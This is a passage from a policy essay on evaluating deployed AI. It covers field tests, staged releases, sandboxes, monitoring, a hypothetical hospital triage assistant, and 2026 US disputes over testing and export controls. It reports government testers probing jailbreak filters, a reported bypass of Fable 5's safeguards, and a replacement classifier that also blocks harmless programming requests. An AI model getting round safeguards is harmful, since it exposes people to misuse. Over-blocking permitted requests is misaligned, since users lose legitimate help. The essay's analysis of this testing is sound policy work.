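Experts and users also disagreed about the same kind of conversation. In the meal planner's field test, users' answers gave a risk score of 2.03, while the experts' labels gave 3.56. A person with coeliac disease, for example, might like a recipe without noticing that it contains wheat. For the television guide, users' answers gave the higher score, 5.00 compared with 3.58. Evaluators should therefore collect both users' answers and experts' labels, and give the experts' labels more weight for anything that affects health.

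Even experts struggled to tell whether an application had broken a rule. In the NIST (2025) report, annotators could not decide in 111 of the 741 judgements made before calibration (15 per cent). If a rule about television plots is this hard to apply, a rule about good medical advice will be harder.

NIST had hoped to learn from a large number of interactions, but 19 field testers are far too few to estimate how often anything goes wrong. About 20 people contributed to ARIA in 2024, none of them full-time, according to Technical.ly. The pilot's lasting product is its method, and in September 2026 NIST published a planning manual for organisations that want to run a similar evaluation. ARIA does not certify products. A NIST official said in GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that agencies and industries would be able to adapt later rounds to the risks they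 are willing to accept.

### Staged release under supervision

In a staged release, a few real people start using the application for something that matters to them. Staff watch the results and widen access if the results are good. A bank might start with 200 customers and a limit of £50 per payment.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks and other financial firms, runs a scheme called AI Live Testing for testing AI close to real use. It asked for views on the idea and got 67 responses, according to its *FS25/5*. Work with the first group of firms was due to begin in October 2025. Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms* names seven participants, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander, and lists uses such as resolving debts, giving financial advice and handling complaints. The testing company Advai provides technical help.

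Eight more firms, among them Barclays, Lloyds, UBS and Experian, began testing in April 2026. Their uses include investment guidance, customer identity checks and agents that make payments. The trials take place in a controlled live market with real customers (Retail Banker International, 2026). They should finish by the end of the year, and the FCA (2026) plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027.

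The FCA has 15 firms taking part and has not yet published results. Its evaluation will be more useful if it reports how often customers lost money or got bad advice, and how many firms changed or dropped a product, than if it only lists good practices. Because the firms volunteered, the group may leave out banks with unreliable products, which have little reason to show them to their regulator.

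The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which oversees medical devices in Britain, runs a scheme called AI Airlock. Manufacturers work with the regulator and outside experts to design a test for a problem that existing rules handle badly, such as detecting that a device has become less accurate since it went on sale. The pilot ran from May 2024 to March 2025 and began with five products, one of them a service for monitoring other AI tools in hospitals. Seven more joined a second phase in the autumn of 2025. The pilot's recommendations go to a national commission on regulating AI in health care. These may lead to changes in guidance for every manufacturer, but taking part does not mean a product is approved.

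Both schemes are versions of a regulatory sandbox, in which a firm tries out a product under supervision and within agreed limits. According to IAPP's *Singapore offers potential blueprint for AI sandbox initiatives*, one count in February 2025 found 23 countries planning sandboxes specifically for AI. Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires each member state to have at least one, which it may share with others. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but negotiators on the Digital Omnibus amendments agreed in May 2026 to move it to 2 August 2027.

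Article 58 leaves the detailed rules to the Commission and makes access free for small companies, apart from exceptional costs. Article 59 lets a sandbox reuse personal data collected for another purpose if the project serves an important public interest, such as health, and anonymous data would not be enough. After the sandbox, a company gets a report it can use to help show that it complies with the Act.

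### Monitoring after release

After the trial, the operator monitors the system by keeping logs, collecting complaints and incident reports, and having specialists regularly review a random sample of cases. The random sample matters because people complain only about mistakes they notice. For example, a patient who doesn't know that the surgery's assistant gave them a later appointment than necessary won't complain about it.

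Operators can also record how often staff overrule the system, which the AI Verify Foundation recommends as a source of evidence. But if nurses reject 12 per cent of suggestions in March and 1 per cent in October, the system may have improved, or the nurses may have stopped checking the suggestions. Reviewing a few of the accepted ones would show which happened.

Kalkar and colleagues argue that independent checks should continue after deployment, because systems change and old results become outdated. These checks cost money every year, and they are the part of testing that an operator will be most tempted to cut after a successful launch. No public programme has yet published monitoring results that compare many applications over time. A government could start by requiring the operators of a few high-risk applications to report the same three or four figures every quarter.

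### A hospital assistant from benchmark to everyday use

Suppose a hospital wants an assistant for its emergency department. Patients describe their symptoms on a tablet, and the assistant asks questions and suggests to a nurse how urgent the case is. The department has 200 patients a day, of whom 20 need urgent care. At present the nurses rate the urgency of 5 per cent of these 20 too low, about one patient a day. All these figures are invented.

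Overall accuracy would be a dangerous measure, because an assistant that rated nobody as urgent would rate 90 per cent of patients correctly. The hospital therefore counts missed urgent patients. It also counts false alarms, because an assistant that rated everyone as urgent would miss nobody but be useless.

| Stage | What happens | Main measure | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The assistant rates 1,000 written cases, 300 of them urgent | Missed urgent cases | It misses more than 15 |
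| Uplift study | 60 nurses rate the same acted patients, half of them with the assistant | Misses and minutes per patient | Nurses with the assistant miss more |
| Replay | The assistant rates last winter's arrivals from their first description of symptoms | Misses by age and language | Any large group has twice the average rate |
| Finished application | Testers connect it to a copy of the record system | Wrong facts and wrong ratings | One patient's details appear in another's record |
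| Field test | 100 volunteers describe symptoms from a card in their own words | Warning signs it fails to ask about | It misses more than 5 of 50 urgent cases |
| Silent running | It rates real patients, but the nurses do not see the ratings | Misses compared with the nurses' | It misses more than they do |
| Staged release | Nurses on one shift see its suggestion after making their own | Misses by nurse and assistant together | The tenth miss comes within the first 100 urgent patients |
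| Monitoring | Senior doctors review 200 urgent cases a month | Misses and waiting times | Misses stay above 8 per cent for two months |

The uplift study is worth running even if the benchmark went well. GovInsider's *Pushing AI to the front of house in healthcare* reports a study at Changi General Hospital in which AI alone diagnosed patients with up to 90 per cent accuracy, while doctors who used AI reached only 76 per cent. A hospital that bought the tool for its doctors because of the first figure would get less accurate diagnoses than it expected. Dr Liew, who heads the hospital's AI office, proposes that the human and the AI do their own tasks separately and in parallel. The staged release partly follows this proposal, since nurses decide before they see the AI's suggestion.

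If one shift sees about seven urgent patients a day, the first 100 in the staged release will take about two weeks. The rule stops the trial if nurse and assistant together miss ten or more of them. If they miss 5 per cent on average, the same as now, there is about a 3 per cent chance that bad luck will stop the trial. The chance of stopping is about 94 per cent if they miss 15 per cent on average, but only about 55 per cent if they miss 10 per cent, twice the current rate.

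A stricter rule would catch more bad assistants but also stop more good ones. The hospital can instead use the rule to guard against a disaster, then run a longer comparison. To tell a miss rate of 5 per cent from one of 8 per cent with 80 per cent reliability, it needs about 1,050 urgent patients with the assistant and as many without it. If the whole department used the assistant every other day, this would take 15 weeks, so a supplier's free one-month trial would be too short.

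Monitoring has the same limits. A monthly sample of 200 urgent cases gives a margin of about 3 percentage points around a miss rate of 5 per cent, so a small rise in the miss rate could go unnoticed for months. Combining a year of samples reduces the margin to less than 1 point. If the supplier installs a new model, the hospital should repeat at least the replay and the tests of the finished application, and run the new model silently for a week or so before the nurses see any suggestions.

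Doctors also have to decide which patients were really urgent. They can look at later outcomes, such as admission to intensive care, but if the assistant wrongly moved a patient up the queue, she will have been treated early, and nobody can be sure how she would have done otherwise. The best available standard is probably the judgment of two senior doctors who read the first notes without seeing either rating.

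### Consent, privacy and the right to stop a trial

Volunteers in a field test can read and sign a consent form, but a patient with chest pain can't be expected to, and an unconscious patient can't. During silent running, the assistant does not affect care, so an ethics committee might accept a notice in the waiting room and an easy way to opt out. Once nurses see its suggestions, patients who are able to decide should have a real choice, including the option of a nurse who works without it. If researchers see during silent running that the assistant has spotted a heart attack the nurse missed, they have to tell her at once, even though this spoils the comparison.

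Article 60 of the AI Act sets rules for testing high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox, including systems that triage emergency patients. The developer submits a plan to the national authority, which normally has 30 days to object. A test can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. Qualified people must oversee the test and be able to reverse or ignore the system's recommendations. Under Article 61, participants give informed consent beforehand. They can leave at any time without giving a reason and ask for their data to be deleted. Medical devices have their own rules on clinical studies, and a hospital may have to follow both sets of rules.

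Privacy is easiest to protect when the data stay where they are. Singapore General Hospital built Peach, a chatbot that advises doctors preparing patients for surgery, and evaluated it on 240 clinical scenarios. Doctors can use Peach only on encrypted, hospital-issued laptops, according to the hospital. Outside testers could likewise work on the hospital's premises without taking records home. But strict protection can leave testers with too little to examine. In the Singapore pilot, confidentiality limited some testers' access to data, instructions and even the application itself.

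A company that follows the agreed sandbox plan in good faith is safe from fines under the AI Act, but it remains liable for damage to others. A patient injured during a hospital trial should not have to work out whether the nurse, the hospital or the supplier was at fault. The simplest arrangement is for the hospital to compensate her and then recover the money from the supplier under a contract they signed before the trial.

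Any nurse on duty should be able to switch the assistant off for her own patients, and the senior doctor on the shift should be able to switch it off for all patients. A safety committee that does not report to the project's managers should check the stopping rules every week. The regulator also needs the power to halt the trial, as EU authorities can in a regulatory sandbox. The supplier may suspend its own product but should have no say in restarting it. These safeguards work only if staff can still sort patients without the assistant, so the hospital should practise a shift without it every few weeks.

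### Policing and the choice between central and sector testing

The FCA and the medicines regulator already know the firms they supervise and can order them to stop doing something, so AISI would waste effort by learning how a mortgage complaint works. Policing is a harder case, because Britain has no counterpart to the medicines regulator for police software. Inspectors examine forces and a professional college writes guidance, but neither has the job of stopping a force from using a badly tested chatbot.

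Relins and Birks explain why this matters more than it used to. A police force that wanted facial recognition needed training data, engineers and a precise definition of the task, and much of that work also produced evidence about errors. With a general-purpose model, a new use takes only a prompt, so safety testing becomes optional. They also doubt the two protections police strategies rely on most. Experts cannot evaluate an unlimited range of tasks, and an officer who checks the output is reading fluent text after the AI has already done the analysis.

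They recommend pausing operational use in policing until there is enough evidence, and creating a national safety infrastructure with the independence and authority to produce that evidence. The pause is reasonable for anything that could affect whether police arrest or charge someone, but it would achieve little for a tool that formats shift rotas. Research could continue during the pause. For example, a national team could have a model summarise closed cases and compare the summaries with what the courts later established.

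England and Wales have 43 territorial police forces. Most would lack the staff to test a model on their own, and if each force tested separately, a supplier whose tool failed in one county could offer it in the next. A central team could build the test once and share the result. But the team would need detectives and lawyers to tell it, for example, that leaving out a witness who supports the suspect's account is far worse than misspelling a street name. Each force would also have to briefly check how the model handles its own paperwork.

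It seems best for a central body to maintain methods and software, test the models that many sectors share, and lend specialists. The sector regulator should decide how many errors are acceptable and whether to approve or stop trials with real people. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which respondents rated independent verification combined with other mechanisms at least as highly as independent verification alone for catching real harms. They also want lawmakers to set criteria for which uses need outside testing, such as how severe and reversible the harm is and whether people can contest a decision. By those criteria, a police force would need an independent test before using AI to write intelligence summaries, but not before using it to draft a newsletter.

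Where a sector has no regulator for its tools, the government has to give some body the power to regulate them. In policing, it could extend the inspectors' remit or give the national body that Relins and Birks propose the right to suspend a tool. AISI could help with methods, but it is a poor choice for deciding whether to suspend a tool because it has no legal powers or experience of police work. Whichever body is chosen should be able to suspend a tool in all 43 forces on the same day, because a fault that officers find in Leeds will probably exist in Cardiff too.

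## From finding to decision: publication, independence and political control

When testers find something serious, they can report it privately to the developer, advise ministers or publish. The government can ask or order the company to delay or limit a release. The harshest measure so far was an American order that took two models off the market in June 2026. It apparently began with a call from another company rather than with a government test.

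### What has followed a worrying result

The best-documented private fix was to Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, filters that detect and block jailbreaks. CAISI and AISI received several early versions and tested them on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the government testers found various vulnerabilities before and after the models were released, and Anthropic used the findings to strengthen the filters. Anthropic benefits from looking cooperative, but it had no obvious reason to invent faults in its own product.

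A private report lets the developer fix a vulnerability before attackers learn of it, but outsiders cannot tell whether the developer attempted a fix or whether it worked. Wählisch points out that companies can mention government testing in their model reports without saying what the testers found or whether they thought the company's response was adequate. Customers may then take the mention of AISI as a seal of approval, though AISI has never offered one.

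The effect of advice to ministers is harder to trace. AISI's letter to Burnham evidently influenced what he told MPs in November, but he could probably have kept the letter private if he had disliked its contents.

Public reports make the most sense for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot repair copies that people already have. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out four days before the model was due to become available for download. A week earlier, CAISI had published an assessment of GLM-5.2, in which the model seemed to resist jailbreaks and agent hijacking better than other downloadable Chinese models. CAISI warned that people who run such a model themselves can still get around its safeguards. A bank choosing a model could use that information, though nobody has shown that either report changed a buyer's mind.

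For closed models, testers could follow the usual practice in software security. They would tell the developer about a fault first and agree a publication date, so that a slow developer could not keep it secret indefinitely.

The documented cases of a limited release and a legal order both occurred in the United States, within two weeks of each other. The table shows how much of the account of that year comes from named sources.

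| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April | Collin Burns leaves CAISI after four days as its head, and Chris Fall replaces him | The change is documented, the motive is not |
| 9 June | Press report that officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments | Unnamed sources |
| 12 June | Commerce Department restricts access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | The letter and Anthropic's statement |
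| 26 June | Partial exemption for Mythos 5. OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 | A second letter and OpenAI's statement |
| 30 June | Commerce Department withdraws the restrictions | Commerce Secretary's statement |
| 8 July | Government clears GPT-5.6 for a broad launch | Press report |
| 20 July | Fall resigns | Commerce Department |
| 3 August | Testing framework is final | Unnamed White House official |
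| October | Plan to move three CAISI officials to the White House | Unnamed officials |
| November | White House withholds key documents on the framework | Its letter to a non-profit |

### CAISI's directors and the pause in publishing

The administration chose Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI and then dropped him. In an August letter, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP wrote that many people blamed the decision to drop him on the administration's hostility to Anthropic. That is plausible, given Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, but no official has confirmed it.

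Fall headed CAISI for three months. The same letter says in one place that he resigned, and in another cites public reporting that the White House ousted him. The Commerce Department confirmed only the resignation, and one of its officials said the appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop*. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. CAISI thus had three heads between April and July, while the government was deciding how to test the most powerful models.

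The instruction to stop publishing is less certain. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* retells a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. According to that report, several officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409. CAISI could continue testing and share its results inside government. The officials were reportedly worried that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyber attacks or develop biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

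The security argument has some merit, because a detailed report on which model is best at breaking into browsers would help a criminal choose one. But CAISI could leave out such details, as it presumably does when it publishes on Chinese models, and the reported pause applied to the assessments as a whole.

If officials did give the instruction, it did not stop CAISI from publishing its assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July. The pause may have covered only American models, or officials may have relaxed it after complaints.

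*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), issued by the Republican senator on 30 June, argues that CAISI's public findings on DeepSeek's security weaknesses helped businesses avoid unsafe products, and that open results help other researchers build better tests. Budd supported the NSA's role in classified testing but also wanted CAISI to publish "to the extent possible". Khanna, the Democrat who wrote the August letter, noted that the administration's own AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study propaganda and censorship in Chinese models and publish "as appropriate". He also asked why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. Members of both parties therefore wanted CAISI to publish more, at least about China.

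### The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had spent weeks working with the US government, AISI and private testers to attack the model's safeguards, and that none of them had found a universal jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the release date several times and that officials had not objected. Axios also reports, from unnamed sources, that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials on the evening of 11 June. Amazon had a report on how to get past some of the safeguards.

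Anthropic received the Commerce Secretary's letter at 5:21 the next afternoon. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees in California, access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. It threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

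Accounts differ on how dangerous the jailbreak was. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that the jailbreak gave access to the model's full ability to find unknown vulnerabilities and write working attack code. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which the company said other public models could also find. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the problem down, because two of its products were off the market. But it said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and officials published nothing that would let an outsider decide between the two accounts.

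The department relied on a 2018 law that lets it control emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule that lets it require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the risk had a factual basis, given the models' reported abilities, but considers the rest of the reasoning new. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and since 2009 it had advised that using software over the cloud is not an export. It had also never used a rule about particular countries to restrict all foreigners. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

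On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Four days later he lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks.

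Anthropic had also trained a new classifier. According to *Redeploying Fable 5*, it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. If the technique was as trivial as Anthropic claimed, the classifier added very little safety and made the product more annoying to use.

By Anthropic's account, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards over which Anthropic had just lost two products. Lutnick may have had intelligence that CAISI lacked, or he may have acted before asking CAISI. The June order is a poor example of a finding leading to a decision, because the finding apparently did not come from a public evaluation body.

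### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. The company said it had shown the government what the model could do and was limiting the release "at their request". Its head, Sam Altman, called this bad news, because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes both statements, along with a press report of 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The government's request is well documented, but the reason for it is not, and no published test result explains it.

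The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that companies now need the government's permission in practice, whatever the executive order says about licensing. The libertarian Cato Institute published a similar argument. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, dislikes the idea of approving models the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines, but thinks the current arrangement may be worse, because a formal regulator would at least have to decide on technical grounds, give reasons and allow appeals. He writes that nobody currently knows what would make a model safe enough to release.

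No one has produced evidence that officials threatened OpenAI. They may not have needed to, since two weeks earlier a competitor had lost its two best models because of a letter that gave no reasons. I would call a single request like this a favour under pressure, but if such requests were repeated I would call them a licensing system.

The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but its main worry is secrecy. For example, officials could give one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other without voters ever knowing. There is no evidence that this has happened, but no published rule would prevent it.

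On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the voluntary testing framework was final but did not describe it, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. Cairncross's office then refused to hand over key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November.

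The government has good reason to keep the test tasks secret, but not the review procedure. A hacker would gain nothing from knowing which official decides, how long a review takes or how a company can object. The largest developers presumably know these rules already, so secrecy mostly keeps them from Congress, the public and smaller competitors.

Control of CAISI has moved towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior CAISI officials would answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. In April, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISI. An unnamed White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By November, ABC News was reporting that CAISI staff answered to the White House.

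President Trump also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The name follows a 29 September order that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The order also explains why CAISI is now called CAISSI.

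Moving the testers closer to the president's advisers may get urgent results to the right people faster, but it also lets those few advisers influence what CAISI tests, what it publishes and what happens to the developer. Their influence already reaches testers abroad, as AISI found in September when the White House asked companies to hold back new models.

### Safeguards and what they cost

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) considers a regulated organisation accountable if others can see what it does, a competent body can make it justify its conduct, and that body can impose consequences. He rates the FDA's oversight of AI medical devices as strong on all three conditions because the agency publishes summaries of its decisions, holds advisory meetings and can order recalls. It is fair to judge regulators by the same conditions. In June the Commerce Department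 could impose consequences on Anthropic, but it gave the public no reasons and did not have to defend its decision to anyone until a customer sued.

A statute could give CAISI its tasks and a duty to publish, for instance within 60 days and without details that would help an attacker. Officials could then not have stopped its reports with an instruction, as they still could have under a law that only established CAISI. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that only Congress can create and fund an independent testing authority. But a statute is hard to change. If Congress listed cyber and biological risks but left out loss of control, CAISI might wait years for a correction. AISI, which has no statute either, would face the same trade-off.

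A fixed term would have protected Burns if the law had allowed dismissal only for misconduct or serious failure. It would not have kept Fall if he wanted to leave. Governments would sometimes have to keep a mediocre director, and American courts have limited how far Congress can shield officials from a president. A weaker rule requiring the Commerce Secretary to give Congress written reasons for a dismissal would be easier to pass and might still have made officials hesitate in April.

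If the criteria had been published, Anthropic would have known in June what it had to fix. Published criteria would also settle what happens if the 30 days run out while the agencies are still testing or still disagree with the developer, a question the Brennan Center raised about the new framework. Companies might build models to satisfy the criteria and neglect everything else. Officials can reduce that risk by publishing the procedure and the kinds of ability that cause concern, while keeping the tasks secret.

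The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes published criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get models early. NIST would write the criteria after consulting the NSA and CISA, and would base them on what an organisation does, such as running critical infrastructure. This would be a fairly easy way to address the fear of favouritism, though a list of eligible organisations might also show attackers where to look for a powerful model.

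The federation's other proposal is for federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to act as outside assessors. The NSA's director has a leading role in setting the threshold for a covered model and also decides which models exceed it, so nobody outside can notice if the threshold is badly designed. The agencies would keep the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services that independent assessors have examined.

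These centres do not depend on money from AI developers, but an extra assessment would take part of a 30-day review. The centres already work for some of the agencies whose judgement they would check, so they are more likely to catch a technical mistake than to resist political pressure. They would not have prevented the June order, which the Commerce Department issued under export law, outside the new framework.

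Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested an independent industry standards body modelled on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves (Сизов, 2026, *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*). Such a body could hire well and would be more independent of the White House, but it would also be closer to the AI companies, a problem that public testing was meant to solve.

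A duty to respond would address findings that go unanswered. The developer would have to tell the testers, within perhaps two weeks, whether it accepted a serious finding and what it had changed. Ministers would have to record what they did in response to a warning. If Anthropic had been under such a duty, the minister who was asked in the House of Lords about jailbreaks in Fable 5 and Mythos could have said whether the company had fixed them. Answering would take staff time, and some answers would have to stay confidential until the vulnerability was fixed. Germany could write the duty into the rules for its new institute, because it has not yet settled Wählisch's questions about who must act and when the public should be told.

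Court review would have forced Lutnick to show evidence, but ordinary litigation is too slow. The controls lasted 18 days, and many lawsuits take longer than that to reach a first hearing. A better rule would let the government stop a model immediately, but the order would lapse after, say, ten days unless a judge had seen the evidence and extended it. The judge could hear classified evidence in private, with help from an independent technical expert. A company would still lose ten days of sales to a mistaken order, and a judge might release a dangerous model because the evidence was incomplete. Even so, this is probably the most useful of the safeguards, because the government could still act in an emergency but would have to justify the order soon afterwards.

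### Bills in Congress

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to combine a temporary power to restrict models with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a possible congressional override. It describes two bills from the summer of 2026, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues. Londoño also wants a statute, but it would cover only significant risks and set firm limits on the regulator.

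The Remote Access Security Act, still pending in June, is narrower and would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown sees the bill as a sign that the department did not already have this power when it wrote to Anthropic. Passing the bill would make a future order like June's easier to defend in court, so if Congress grants the power, it should also require the department to give reasons for using it.

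In June, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts. The Next Web reported in October that Politico had obtained a draft bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress. Under it, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

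The draft would have given Anthropic the hearing it did not get in June. But "imminent" and "catastrophic" set a demanding standard. A test can show that a model completes a network attack in six of ten attempts without showing whether anyone is about to use it that way. A court applying the draft strictly might have to wait until an attack was under way. A company that writes the standard for blocking its own products will prefer a high one, so Congress would do better to keep the draft's court hearing but set a lower threshold for a short suspension.

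None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### How to judge an evaluation body

Wählisch suggests asking whether an evaluation led a company to change a model, helped an authority prevent an incident, improved the defences of critical infrastructure, or produced tools that others adopted. Counting reports doesn't show this, because a body can publish dozens that nobody acts on. When details must stay secret, the body can publish totals and anonymised cases.

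An evaluation body can overstate how many improvements it caused if it counts faults that developers already knew about or repairs that don't work. Suppose a body reports 40 faults in a year and developers show that they already knew of 15. They repair 20 of the other 25, but four of the repairs fail a retest. The body can fairly claim 16 improvements, and it should also report that developers did not try to repair five of the new faults. It should report serious faults separately, or its staff will have a reason to collect easy ones.

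Claims about prevented incidents are weaker because nobody can observe an attack that did not happen. The best evidence would be a warning followed by a repair and then a failed attack on the same weakness. For instance, a hospital might fix a vulnerability after advice from AISI and later find in its logs that someone had tried to exploit it. For a tool such as Inspect, the number of downloads is weak evidence. The number of tests that other institutes have run with it and the number of faults they found are more informative.

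An evaluation body should also count its mistakes, both the dangers it missed and the false alarms it raised. CAISI and AISI had both worked with Anthropic on its safeguards before Amazon reported a way to bypass the ones on Fable 5. Either the government's testers missed a dangerous technique, or the technique was as harmless as Anthropic said and the government withdrew two models from hundreds of millions of people over a false alarm. CAISI has tested the safeguards and could say which happened without describing the technique.
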